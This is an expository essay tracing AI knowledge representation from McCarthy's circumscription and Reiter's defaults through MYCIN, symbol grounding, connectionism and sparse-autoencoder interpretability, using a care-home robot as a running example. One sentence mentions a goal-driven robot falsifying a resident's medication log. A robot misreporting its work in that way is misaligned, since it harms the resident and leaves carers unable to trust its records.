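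Before the nurse's entry, the facts are consistent with nothing being abnormal, so Ab is empty in every minimal model and MayGive(aspirin, ann) is true in all of them. After the entry, the pair of aspirin and Ann is abnormal in every model, so the prescription rule no longer applies to it. The robot can no longer conclude that it may give Ann the aspirin, but it cannot conclude that it may not unless the designers add a prohibition. The example relies on the later version, which McCarthy (1986) described in *Logic in AI*, where every other predicate may change while Ab is minimized. In the 1980 version the other predicates stayed fixed. A model in which Ann may not have the aspirin would then have counted as minimal, because with MayGive(aspirin, ann) fixed as false the pair has to be abnormal. So the robot could not have concluded that it may give her the aspirin even before the allergy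 was recorded.

Circumscription can also limit which things exist. McCarthy imagined giving someone the old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat boat. The solver answers that they should walk to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. If bridges are ruled out, he proposes a helicopter, and when told the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. Circumscribing the puzzle gives the conclusion that there are no bridges, helicopters or leaks except those that the statement implies. But McCarthy wrote that with six real people on a real river bank, one would treat this conclusion only as a hypothesis.

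### What the repairs cost

Neither method preserves truth. If Ann is allergic and nobody has recorded it, every sentence about her in the robot's knowledge base may be true while the robot's conclusion is false. Both methods deliberately break the third of the four rules, because a sound inference rule could not reach the conclusion.

The word "consistent" creates a worse problem. To apply a default, the robot has to establish that something does *not* follow from its beliefs, and Church and Turing showed that no program can always do that in first-order logic. McCarthy and Hayes had already remarked that their version of the rule was "non-computable". A robot with one second to decide will assume there is no contradiction if it hasn't found one. If it would have needed two seconds to find Ann's allergy, it offers her the aspirin. Unlike in a classical system, stopping early can add false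 conclusions.

One drawback of circumscription, which McCarthy noted in his closing remarks, is that its results depend on the predicates the designer uses. A designer can describe the same tower of blocks by which block is *on* which, by which is *above* which, or by heights and positions, and circumscription may lead to different conjectures for each. In classical logic, a faithful translation from one vocabulary to another doesn't change the consequences, but with circumscription, a designer can change what the robot believes just by redescribing the same facts.

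### Nixon and the gun

Defaults can also conflict. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Applying either default makes the other inapplicable, because its assumption is no longer consistent with what has been concluded. So there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

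Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one extension and working within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that his logic gives no way to pick one out, and they counted as conclusions only the sentences found in every extension. By that test, whether Nixon is a pacifist remains open, which seems right. Sometimes there is a sensible way to choose between extensions. Most birds fly and penguins do not, so a default about penguins should override one about birds. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gives a formal version of this preference for more specific knowledge. It does not settle Nixon's case, since neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other group.

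Hanks and McDermott then found a case where everyone knows the right answer and the logics do not deliver it. This is the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

1. In the starting situation, S0, a certain person is alive.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to the person's staying alive, and the person is dead afterwards.
4. If a fact holds, and an event is not abnormal with respect to that fact, the fact still holds after the event.

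McCarthy hoped the last axiom would solve the frame problem. It replaces the thousands of frame axioms with one, and circumscribing abnormality is supposed to determine which facts persist. If someone loads the gun, waits while nothing of interest happens, and then shoots, two courses of events satisfy the axioms with minimal abnormality.

| Situation | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
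| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Working forwards from S0, and assuming at each step that nothing is abnormal, gives the intended course. The person survives the loading, the gun stays loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 then forces an abnormality at the shot. Working backwards from the end, and assuming that the shot is not abnormal with respect to staying alive, gives the other course. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 something about the wait was abnormal.

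Each course of events requires its abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. It therefore follows only that the person is alive or dead in S3. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same thing happens in Reiter's logic, with a single default and no apparent conflict, and in the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle. The care robot could load Bob's sleeping tablet into a dispenser, wait, and dispense it to him, yet be unable to conclude that he will fall asleep.

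The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the course of events in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This gives the right result for the gun. But Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years pass between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun had been unloaded, while Shoham's preference would still imply that it was loaded. Their deeper objection was that the right result came entirely from Shoham's preference. Circumscription was supposed to be a general method that reached the right conclusions without special guidance. If the designer must first decide which conclusions are right and then find a formula that selects them, the formula contributes little, and its consequences in a large knowledge base may surprise its author.

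McCarthy took the difficulty seriously and gave another example, due to Vladimir Lifschitz. Block A is to be moved onto block B, and then B onto C, but a block with something on top cannot move. We expect the first move to succeed and so prevent the second. In the other minimal model, the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. The relevant axiom is "if the first move succeeds, the second does not", which in classical logic is equivalent to "the two moves do not both succeed". This treats the two moves symmetrically, so the axiom's truth conditions do not distinguish the cause from the effect. McCarthy concluded that either the notation would have to represent causes explicitly, or the method would have to depend on which side of the "if … then" a statement was on. He did not expect that to be easy.

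Many proposals followed. Baker and Ginsberg added another in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, remarking that after so many responses it was hard to imagine what one more could contribute.

### Reiter's "sometimes"

The solution that lasted best for this kind of problem gave up nonmonotonic inference. In 1991 Reiter published *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus: A Simple Solution (Sometimes)*, to shorten its title a little. It builds on ideas from several other researchers and replaces the frame axioms with one successor-state axiom for each fluent. The general form is:

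F is true after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false.

For the gun, with do(a, s) as the situation after action a, this gives:

- Loaded(do(a, s)) if and only if a = load, or Loaded(s).
- Alive(do(a, s)) if and only if Alive(s), and it is not the case that a = shoot and Loaded(s).

Loading makes the gun loaded in S1. Waiting leaves it loaded in S2, so the shot kills. The axiom for Loaded now rules out the unintended course of events, in which the gun is loaded before the wait and unloaded after it. The axioms also have the asymmetry that McCarthy missed, because each one determines what holds after an action from what held before it.

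The care robot's five facts need five successor-state axioms instead of 20 frame axioms and five effect axioms. In the home with 50 actions and 200 facts, 200 successor-state axioms and 50 axioms stating when each action is possible replace about 10,000. The program also needs a rule that different action names stand for different actions, which is easy to add. Without it, the program could not infer that waiting is not shooting.

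The "sometimes" covers several conditions. The designer must know every way in which any action can make each fact true or false. No action may make the same fact true and false at once, and each action must have a definite outcome. The designer must also work out any indirect effects beforehand and write them in. If a cup stands on box B, the axiom for the cup's position has to mention pushing the box, just as the STRIPS delete list did.

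All the reasoning is then classical and sound, so its conclusions are rigid again. If someone opens the gun after the wait and finds it empty, the robot cannot withdraw its belief that the gun was loaded. The observation contradicts the axioms, and from a contradiction everything follows. Under circumscription, the assumption that nothing else changes the gun can be revised, whereas the successor-state axiom states it as a fact. The method also leaves the qualification problem unsolved, since an axiom for when the robot can open a door must either list everything that might jam it or wrongly treat a partial list as complete.

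### McDermott changes his mind

Drew McDermott helped to invent nonmonotonic logic and later helped to show what was wrong with it. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) criticised the whole logic-based programme, beginning with Patrick Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto*. The manifesto had called for an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, without worrying yet about the programs that would use it.

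The logicist argument, as McDermott reconstructed it, starts from the widely accepted premise in AI that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge. It adds that people can and should write that knowledge down before they write the programs. To do so, they need a notation whose meaning does not depend on the programs, and formal logic supplies one through its interpretations. But that kind of meaning justifies only deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The plan therefore works only if a good part of thinking is deduction, and McDermott had come to believe that it is not. For example, a robot that finds Ann drowsy beside an empty bottle of sedatives should suspect an overdose, but it cannot deduce one from what it has seen.

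McDermott also considered a possible fix, in which a second layer of axioms, a "meta-theory", specifies how the program should use the first. He thought there was nothing general to say about such layers, and that anyone who built a powerful one "might as well admit that we are programming after all".

The journal printed the paper with a set of commentaries, and not all of them defended logic. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott had not gone far enough. He had wanted to work out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain from facts about topology, geometry and materials, all written in one language. Bobrow and Stefik replied that a three-dimensional model would make some of those inferences easy, and that a program could keep separate representations consistent. They thought logic's only advantage was that it made soundness explicit, and that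 it should be used to show people how a line of reasoning led to its result. Search methods guided by knowledge should find that line of reasoning. They also rejected the rule that the knowledge should be written down before the program. In their experience of building expert systems, much of what an expert knows emerges only when the expert sees a program do something stupid.

Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the criticism but wanted to keep part of the method. He treated reasoning as something an agent does, so that each step should be judged by whether it is rational given what the agent wants, and he held that most rational steps are not deductions. He interpreted a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and argued that defaults understood this way are computable. He kept the principle of specifying a program before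 implementing it, but extended the specification to preferences and plans as well as facts. Doyle pointed out that of two agents with the same beliefs, one may be competent and the other comatose because their motivations differ. If he is right, an engineer who knows only a robot's factual beliefs cannot predict its inferences.

McCarthy's reply, in his draft notes, was more stubborn. He had never thought the logical approach would be easy, and he was "not discouraged". His optimism rested mainly on nonmonotonic reasoning, which researchers had barely begun to explore. He said he would carry on even if the outlook was as gloomy as McDermott said, largely because logic was what he knew how to do, and because the alternatives, which McDermott had left undefined, had not solved the hard problems either. That last point was fair in 1986. It supports continuing the research but does not show that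 McDermott was wrong about how much of thinking is deduction.

### Degrees of certainty

Another way to handle exceptions is to let the rules be uncertain. McCarthy and Hayes had resisted attaching probabilities to every sentence, arguing that people do not ordinarily have the numbers and that it is unclear what number to give a sentence beginning with "every". McCarthy later added that someone who hears the missionaries puzzle settles on the ordinary reading before thinking to ask how likely a bridge is.

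MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, used rougher numbers. Each of its several hundred rules had a certainty factor between –1 and 1 that a doctor supplied. One rule was that if an organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. If a second rule supported the same conclusion, the program combined the two positive factors x and y as x + y – xy, so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82 in either order. If the certainty of a rule's condition was only 0.5, the program multiplied the rule's factor by 0.5, so 0.7 became 0.35.

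Rule-based systems were attractive because they were modular. An expert could state one rule at a time, and engineers could add or delete it without changing the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), by David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, distinguished this freedom to edit rules one by one, which MYCIN had, from the stronger property that a rule remains correct whatever else is in the knowledge base. Strictly true logical rules have both properties. If "A implies B" and A are both true, then B is true, whatever else the system learns. Heckerman and Horvitz argued that uncertain rules rarely have the stronger property.

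For example, suppose the robot finds Ann's pill box empty. The box is always empty after Ann takes her pills. If she hasn't taken them, it is empty only when the cleaner has tipped it out, which happens one day in ten. An empty box is then ten times as likely if Ann has taken her pills as if she has not. Heckerman had shown how to translate such a ratio, L, into a certainty factor, which is 1 – 1/L when L is at least 1. So the empty box supports "Ann has taken her pills" with a factor of 0.9. Then the cleaner reports having tipped the box out that morning. By itself this report is not evidence about whether Ann took her pills, so its factor is 0, and MYCIN's formula leaves the total at 0.9. The correct total is 0, because the cleaner has explained the empty box. No fixed factor for the cleaner's report can be right, since the report should have no effect before the robot has seen the box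 but should cancel the 0.9 afterwards.

Heckerman's translation also shows that combining x and y as x + y – xy amounts to multiplying the two ratios, which is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If two nurses copy the same remark into two records, and each record has a certainty factor of 0.6, the program combines them into 0.84 even though both records rest on the same remark.

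The Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl and others developed in the same decade deal with both cases by recording what depends on what. For the pill box, a network stores the probability that the box is empty for each combination of possible causes. It then calculates the correct probability, but the designers have to consider the pills and the cleaner together and can no longer write the rule about the box on its own.

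### Flexible conclusions and less readable rules

Defaults and circumscription remove the rigidity of conclusions, so the robot withdraws the permission when the nurse enters the allergy. They also loosen the rigidity of parts, though the atoms keep their meanings. The default about prescriptions permits Ann's aspirin in one knowledge base but not in another, so an engineer can't tell what it contributes without knowing what else the robot believes. The classical robot with 90 prescriptions and one rule derived exactly 90 permissions. With the default, it derives at most 90, and the exact number depends on how thoroughly the nurses have recorded allergies.

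Default reasoning makes omissions more dangerous. When a fact is missing from a classical knowledge base, the robot draws fewer conclusions, but when an allergy is missing from one that uses defaults, the robot draws an extra, harmful conclusion. The designers can reverse the default so that the robot refuses to give a drug unless someone has recorded an allergy check, but then Ann misses some doses. Logic can express either policy equally well, so people who know which mistake is worse have to choose between them.

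MYCIN combines flexible conclusions with rigid rules, and the combination is unreliable. The total for a conclusion rises and falls as evidence comes in, but each rule adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is known. The total is therefore wrong whenever pieces of evidence depend on one another, so an engineer can predict the arithmetic exactly and still not be able to trust the answer.

This work did not address rigid goals. If anything, better everyday reasoning would make a robot more skilful at falsifying Ann's medication log.

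## 1975–2026: Whether a single symbol can have a clear meaning

Under the rule of clear atoms, each symbol must have a readable meaning by itself. The care robot's symbols seem to meet this rule easily because anyone who knows English can read Prescribed(aspirin, ann), but the English words are there for the engineers, and the inference engine would run just as well without them. Eleven years before he criticised the logic-based programme, Drew McDermott suggested a way to test how much of a program's apparent knowledge depends on such words.

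### The renaming test

Many programs of the 1970s kept their knowledge in a semantic network, a diagram of labelled nodes joined by labelled links. A network might join HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND by a link marked IS-A, and its author would then claim that the program knew happiness to be a state of mind. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, told programmers to replace names in key places with gensyms, the meaningless labels that a LISP system generates on demand. STATE-OF-MIND might become G1073, and the program would then contain IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious" (quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You*, Read the Sequences).

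McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what the programmer hopes the program does. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) covers his advice on naming procedures, which is that someone who has named a main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether it still seems to understand anything. The "is a" link was a favourite target. Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that McDermott gave it three pages and admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

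The care robot's knowledge base looks like this after renaming:

1. G1(G2, G3)
2. For every x and y: if G1(x, y), then G4(x, y)

The engine still derives G4(G2, G3) in the same number of steps. A small pattern remains, in which one relation holds between two things and a second holds wherever the first does. Thousands of subjects fit that pattern, including the arithmetical one about 3 and 7.

Yudkowsky's conclusion was harsher than McDermott's: "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." He compared such a program to a machine that stores the line Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen. If someone erases the line, the machine cannot work it out again, and a person has to retype it. By this standard, a system knows only what it could regenerate. McCarthy's advice taker would fail, because it was meant to get its facts from a teacher, which he saw as an advantage. The standard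 seems too strict, though, since Ann knows her date of birth but could not work it out again if she forgot it and lost her papers.

The test is stronger evidence against claims that a program understands something than against claims that engineers can predict its behavior by reading it. Labels on a fuse box help people even though they don't affect how the fuses work. But labels help only while somebody keeps them correct. Suppose a designer changes the rules so that MayGive also covers drugs that residents may take unsupervised, but keeps the name. The engine runs as before, but the next engineer to read the rules misunderstands them.

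### Smith's two clauses

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith put the underlying assumption into words. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, called it the knowledge representation hypothesis and attributed it to most AI researchers of the time. It holds that any mechanical process that behaves intelligently contains structures of which two things are true:

- (a) Outside observers naturally take the structures to be a propositional account of what the process knows.
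- (b) Whatever observers make of them, the structures "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge.

"Formal" means that the machinery responds only to the shapes of the structures. Smith's example is a process that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. It would contain an ingredient that we read as that proposition, and the same ingredient would cause its answers when somebody asks where dinosaurs lived or why they died out.

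Either clause can hold without the other. The comments that programmers write in their code satisfy (a), but the computer skips them. A number that a draughts program has tuned by playing thousands of games satisfies something like (b), although nobody would read it as a statement. A logic-based design is meant to satisfy both, because the engine uses the same sentence that the engineer reads. If the two differed, reading the knowledge base would reveal little about the machine.

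Smith found it almost a joke that programmers call the blindly formal part of a LISP system its "interpreter", because it turns (+ 2 3) into 5 without using the fact that the numeral 2 stands for a number. He saw no reason to believe the strong form of the hypothesis, that knowing must work this way, and he doubted even the weaker claim that a knower could be built this way. He thought one should analyse what symbols stand for separately from what effects they have, and only then ask how the two relate.

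### Swapping Ann and Bob

True sentences and valid inference can leave open what a symbol stands for. Suppose that the care home has two residents and the knowledge base contains four sentences: Resident(ann), Resident(bob), Neighbour(ann, bob) and Neighbour(bob, ann). If "ann" stands for Bob and "bob" for Ann, all four sentences are still true, and so is everything that follows from them.

An extra fact seems to prevent this. If Ann has a prescription for aspirin and Bob has none, then Prescribed(aspirin, ann) is true when "ann" stands for Ann and false when it stands for Bob. But an interpretation also settles what the predicates stand for, and those can change too:

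| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ann | Ann | Bob |
| bob | Bob | Ann |
| Prescribed(x, y) | A doctor has prescribed x to y | The same, except that for Ann one consults Bob's prescriptions, and for Bob one consults Ann's |

In the swapped interpretation, "ann" refers to Bob, and the predicate, when applied to Bob, depends on Ann's prescriptions. Ann has one for aspirin, so the sentence is still true. If we redefine every other predicate in the same way, the two changes cancel in every sentence, so no added axiom can be true in one interpretation and false in the other. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this kind of argument famous in 1981 with a scheme in which "cat" refers to cherries and every sentence keeps its truth value.

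So inference alone does not determine what a symbol refers to. The real robot still takes the tablet to the right woman because its navigation software connects the symbol ann to room 12, where Ann lives. That connection depends on the robot's wiring and the building's doors rather than on a proof.

### Dense axioms

Patrick Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto* addressed the milder form of the problem by asking for many axioms about each concept. A thin set leaves the meanings of its symbols too loose, and each further axiom excludes more accidental readings. For example, "is less than" no longer fits as a reading once the robot's two sentences are joined by the axioms that every prescription has a date and comes from exactly one doctor, that no permitted dose comes before that date, and that a prescription lapses after a year.

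Density cannot exclude the swapped interpretation, which has the same structure as the intended one but changes which individual fills which place. At best, it can ensure that every remaining interpretation has the right structure. This still helps engineers find mistaken or missing axioms, because these errors often allow a silly interpretation that an engineer can describe. Density is also hard to measure, because the number of facts in a text depends on how one divides it into sentences. Hayes's plan was little tested. He wanted a committee to divide up everyday physics, formalise it and meet to fit the parts together, but the committee never met.

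### Grounding symbols in perception

The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought that more axioms were the wrong remedy. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner goes from entry to entry without ever finding out what anything means. People who decipher ancient scripts can do something similar only because they already know another language and know about the world. Harnad added that having all of Chinese literature would not help the learner either.

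Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols could have meanings that don't depend on the meanings in a reader's head. He also blamed it for the frame problem. If a program answers sensibly about a scene but turns out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after a call ends, he thought, the program was never describing anything, and its programmer had been reading the knowledge into it. That diagnosis is doubtful for the technical frame problem, which Reiter solved for a class of cases without connecting symbols to objects in the world.

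Harnad's own proposal has three layers:

1. Iconic representations are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them, a system can judge how alike two sights are.
2. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from whatever might be confused with them. These let the system identify a horse as a horse, and the name "horse" attaches here.
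3. Symbolic representations combine the grounded names. "Zebra" is "horse" and "stripes".

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra on first sight from the description "a horse with stripes" alone. Harnad suggested using a neural network to learn the features in the middle layer of his design, since networks are good at finding patterns, and symbols for combinations such as "horse with stripes".

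For the care robot, this means learning to recognise Ann's face and attaching the symbol ann to the recogniser. The swapped interpretation then becomes less plausible, because Ann is what triggers the symbol. Other symbols are harder to attach this way. A camera can pick out a tablet, but nothing in a tablet's appearance shows that a doctor prescribed it, and it isn't obvious which conjunction of visible categories would define "prescribed" or "may".

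Grounding also makes a design harder to read. Before, an engineer could learn everything the system held about Ann by reading the sentences that mention her, but now part of what "ann" contributes depends on a trained recogniser full of numbers, which may mistake Anna for Ann on a dark morning. Loosemore's list permits this by treating the recogniser as a subsystem outside the core. Harnad rejected that division, arguing that treating perception as a peripheral device trivialises the task of picking out what symbols refer to.

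He conceded in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind. An engineer who only wants a machine that performs well has no reason to require that its symbols have their own meanings, though grounded symbols might help robots perform better.

### The case for syntax

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport defended the opposite view, that the relations among symbols can be enough for understanding. His *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* gives three reasons. First, a system can take in its interpretations as further symbols. A stored image of Ann and the symbol "ann" are then in the same memory, and the link between them is one more internal relation. Second, understanding one thing in terms of another has to stop somewhere, and it stops with a system that one understands simply by being used to working with it, as people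 understand the language they think in. Third, a link to the outside world makes no difference, from the inside, to how somebody understands a word.

Rapaport's example is Cassie, a simulated agent whose knowledge is a network of propositions. When Cassie hears someone say that a thing "is round", she builds a node for the concept. When she learns that round things have curved surfaces, that link becomes part of what "round" means to her. Each node gains meaning as her network grows. NARS, a general-intelligence design that reasons from limited experience, likewise ties a term's meaning to its relations with other terms. Rapaport accepted that Cassie has no access to the relation between her word and an actual round object, and that only a second agent who observes both can assert that the relation holds.

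He also replied to McDermott's test by quoting Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who claimed that if one renamed every symbol in a very large knowledge base such as Lenat's Cyc to G001, G002 and so on, people could work out the original names from the pattern. He cited a similar idea of Rudolf Carnap's from 1928, in which one can identify the stations on a railway map without place names from how the lines join. This works only if the map has no symmetry. If two small stations lie at the ends of identical branches off the same junction, nobody can tell them apart without visiting one. Lenat and Feigenbaum also said that people would recover the names using "our knowledge of the world", which is what the renamed program was supposed to have.

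In a foreword in *Epistemology and Cognition*, Fetzer (1991) reported Jahren's objection that Rapaport's earlier work assumes what it sets out to prove. The objection has some force, since "from the inside" already supposes that the symbol system has an inside. But much of Rapaport's disagreement with Harnad comes from the two asking different questions. If two identical care homes each had a robot in exactly the same internal state, Rapaport would say that both robots understand "ann" in the same way. An outside observer would add that they refer to different women, which is what matters to a resident waiting for her aspirin.

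Language models provide some evidence on this argument. The Universe of Discourse (2026), a blog, returned to an old complaint about SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could discuss toy blocks in English. SHRDLU could not have handled an offer to trade a frog for a water pistol, because it had no model of trading or property. The blog concludes that a large language model does have such a model, "or at least of how we talk about such things". The qualification matters because Harnad's claim was about meaning, and he never said that a learner with a library could not produce fluent Chinese. Still, the relations among words contain far more information about trading and water pistols than his dictionary example suggests.

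### A concept spread over many units

All of these writers, apart from Harnad in his middle layer, assumed one symbol for each concept. The rival view gained ground with *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. They modelled thinking with networks of simple units, each of which has an activity level and affects others through weighted connections. People who worked this way called themselves connectionists.

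Distributed representations, in which concepts share units, save space. Eight units can represent eight concepts if each unit stands for one concept, but 70 if each concept is a pattern of four active units. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Because the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas share many units, strengthening the connections from one also strengthens many from the other, so the network generalizes to gorillas without the rule that a logical system would need.

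The drawback is that a network of this kind is harder to read. If clause (a) of Smith's hypothesis requires a part that an observer would naturally read as a proposition, the network does not obviously have one. The renaming test cannot be applied to it, because it has no names to remove.

### Settling on an answer

Connectionist networks also replaced proof with weak-constraint relaxation. Each connection is a constraint on two units that can be violated, and the units adjust until they satisfy as many constraints as they can, with stronger constraints counting for more.

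Ann's pill box makes a small example. It needs three units, each with the value +1 for "yes" and –1 for "no": whether Ann has taken her pills, whether the box is empty and whether the cleaner has tipped it out. For clarity, each unit here has a readable label, which a distributed network would not give it. The weights are invented:

- Taken and empty should agree: weight +2.
- Empty and tipped should agree: weight +1.
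- Taken and tipped should disagree, since one explanation is enough: weight –3.

In classical logic, these three demands would be a contradiction, because if taken equals empty and empty equals tipped, then taken equals tipped, which the last demand forbids. The network simply has to leave something unsatisfied. Its energy measures how badly it is doing:

E = –(sum of w_ij s_i s_j)

The sum goes over each pair of units once, with w_ij the weight between units i and j, and s_i and s_j their values. A pair that meets its demand lowers E by the size of its weight, and a pair that breaks it raises E by the same amount. The robot sees that the box is empty, so that unit stays at +1, which leaves four possible states:

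| Taken | Tipped | Demands broken | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | empty and tipped agree | –4 |
| no | yes | taken and empty agree | –2 |
| yes | yes | taken and tipped disagree | 0 |
| no | no | all three | 6 |

Suppose both open units start at "no", where E is 6. The units take turns. Each multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight connecting them, adds up the results, and switches to "yes" if the total is positive and to "no" if it is negative. If the "taken" unit goes first, its total is 2 × 1 + (–3) × (–1) = 5, so it switches to "yes" and E falls to –4. The "tipped" unit's total is then 1 × 1 + (–3) × 1 = –2, so it stays at "no". Nothing changes after that, and the network's answer is that Ann took her pills.

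Now the cleaner reports having tipped out the box, which fixes the "tipped" unit at "yes". The total for "taken" becomes 2 – 3 = –1, so that unit switches to "no". The network has withdrawn its conclusion without a rule about exceptions. But "no" is too strong, because Ann may still have taken her pills, and a unit that can only be "yes" or "no" cannot represent that uncertainty.

The order of updating can also matter. If the network starts again without the report and the "tipped" unit updates first, that unit gets 1 + 3 = 4 and switches to "yes". The "taken" unit then gets –1 and stays at "no". The network is now stuck at E = –2, in a state that implies a cleaner was responsible, although nobody has mentioned one. A better state exists, but the network would have to pass through a worse one to reach it. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's Boltzmann machine, a network of the mid-1980s, reduces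 this risk by making the units switch partly at random and gradually lowering the randomness.

The Rumelhart group applied relaxation to a larger network, with 40 units for features of rooms, such as having an oven or a bath. They set the weights from people's descriptions of rooms. With "oven" fixed, the network filled in the other features of a kitchen. With "bed" and "sofa" both fixed, it settled on a large, well-furnished bedroom with a fireplace, although nobody had defined such a room. The effect of "sofa" thus depended on which other features were present, which is the opposite of rigidity of parts. Loosemore later based his alternative to logic-based designs on this kind of process.

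### John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks lack a property that every mind has, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and anyone who can say one can say the other.

If thoughts are built like sentences, it is easy to explain why a mind that can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John." Both thoughts have the same parts, and "loves" has a place for the lover and a place for the loved, which the mind can fill either way. A network with separate units for John, loving and the girl represents both thoughts alike, by turning on all three. One could add units for John-as-lover and the girl-as-loved, but John-as-loved would be another unit, and a network could have John-as-lover without it.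 Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that the brain might be a network that carries out symbol processing, but said that connectionism would then describe the hardware and the theory of thinking would still be the classical one. Harnad accepted that networks fail this condition for being symbol systems, which is why he wanted a hybrid.

Paul Smolensky took up the challenge with what he called tensor products. Represent John by the pair of numbers (1, 1) and the girl by (1, –1). Represent the role of lover by (1, 1) and the role of loved by (1, –1). To bind a person to a role, multiply each number for the person by each number for the role, which gives four numbers:

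- John as lover: (1, 1, 1, 1). The girl as loved: (1, –1, –1, 1). Adding them gives John loves the girl: (2, 0, 0, 2).
- The girl as lover: (1, 1, –1, –1). John as loved: (1, –1, 1, –1). Adding them gives the girl loves John: (2, 0, 0, –2).

The two thoughts are now different patterns over the same four units, and none of the units stands for John or for loving. A simple calculation recovers the parts. Multiplying the first two numbers of (2, 0, 0, 2) by the lover's pair and adding the products gives 2, and the last two numbers also give 2. Halving both results gives (1, 1), so the lover is John. The same steps on (2, 0, 0, –2) give (1, –1), the girl.

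Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that such a pattern doesn't really contain its parts. The written sentence "John loves the girl" contains the word "John", which can affect what happens next, whereas (2, 0, 0, 2) has no separate part that stands for John. They also pointed out that a network *can* use tensor products but need not, so its design doesn't explain why all minds are systematic. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a network can compute with the pattern as if it had extracted the part, and its behaviour is the same whether or not the part is "really there". The second is a fair point about explanation, but it matters less to an engineer, who needs only one network that works. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published such a network in 2023. After training on a long series of small invented languages, it combined newly learned words about as systematically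 as people did on the same test.

This debate still gives logic-based designers some comfort. Smolensky's patterns are systematic because he chose the pairs of numbers and knows how to decode them. A network that learns from data forms patterns nobody chose, so someone has to work out afterwards how to decode them.

### Looking for single meanings in trained networks

Researchers examining trained language models found that most individual units respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of activity across many units, and these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to recover the directions. It learns a long list of them, called features, and describes each state of the model as a sum of features, each with a strength.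 Training rewards accurate reproduction of the state and penalizes the total strength of the features, so the network learns to use few features at a time.

Suppose the list contains a direction for Ann, (1, 0), one for Bob, (0, 1), and one for the kettle, (0.6, 0.8), and two units have the values (3, 4). The autoencoder could represent these values as 3 of Ann plus 4 of Bob, with a penalty of 7, or as 5 of the kettle, with a penalty of 5. It picks the kettle because the penalty is lower. If Ann and Bob are both in the room, that answer is wrong. The answer depends on the assumption that few concepts are present at once and on which directions are on the list.

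In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activity recorded from the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, as it processed text. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. Many features had a recognisable subject. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and to photographs of it, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activity from text.

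Such a label could easily be a wishful mnemonic, so the team also tested the feature's effects. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Each feature had begun as a numbered direction, and the researchers worked out its name from what activated it and what it did. At least for this one concept, the results are evidence for both of Smith's clauses, because observers read the feature as standing for the bridge and the feature helps to produce talk about the bridge. But Smith's first clause is about propositions, and a list of active features does not show which statements about the bridge the model holds true.

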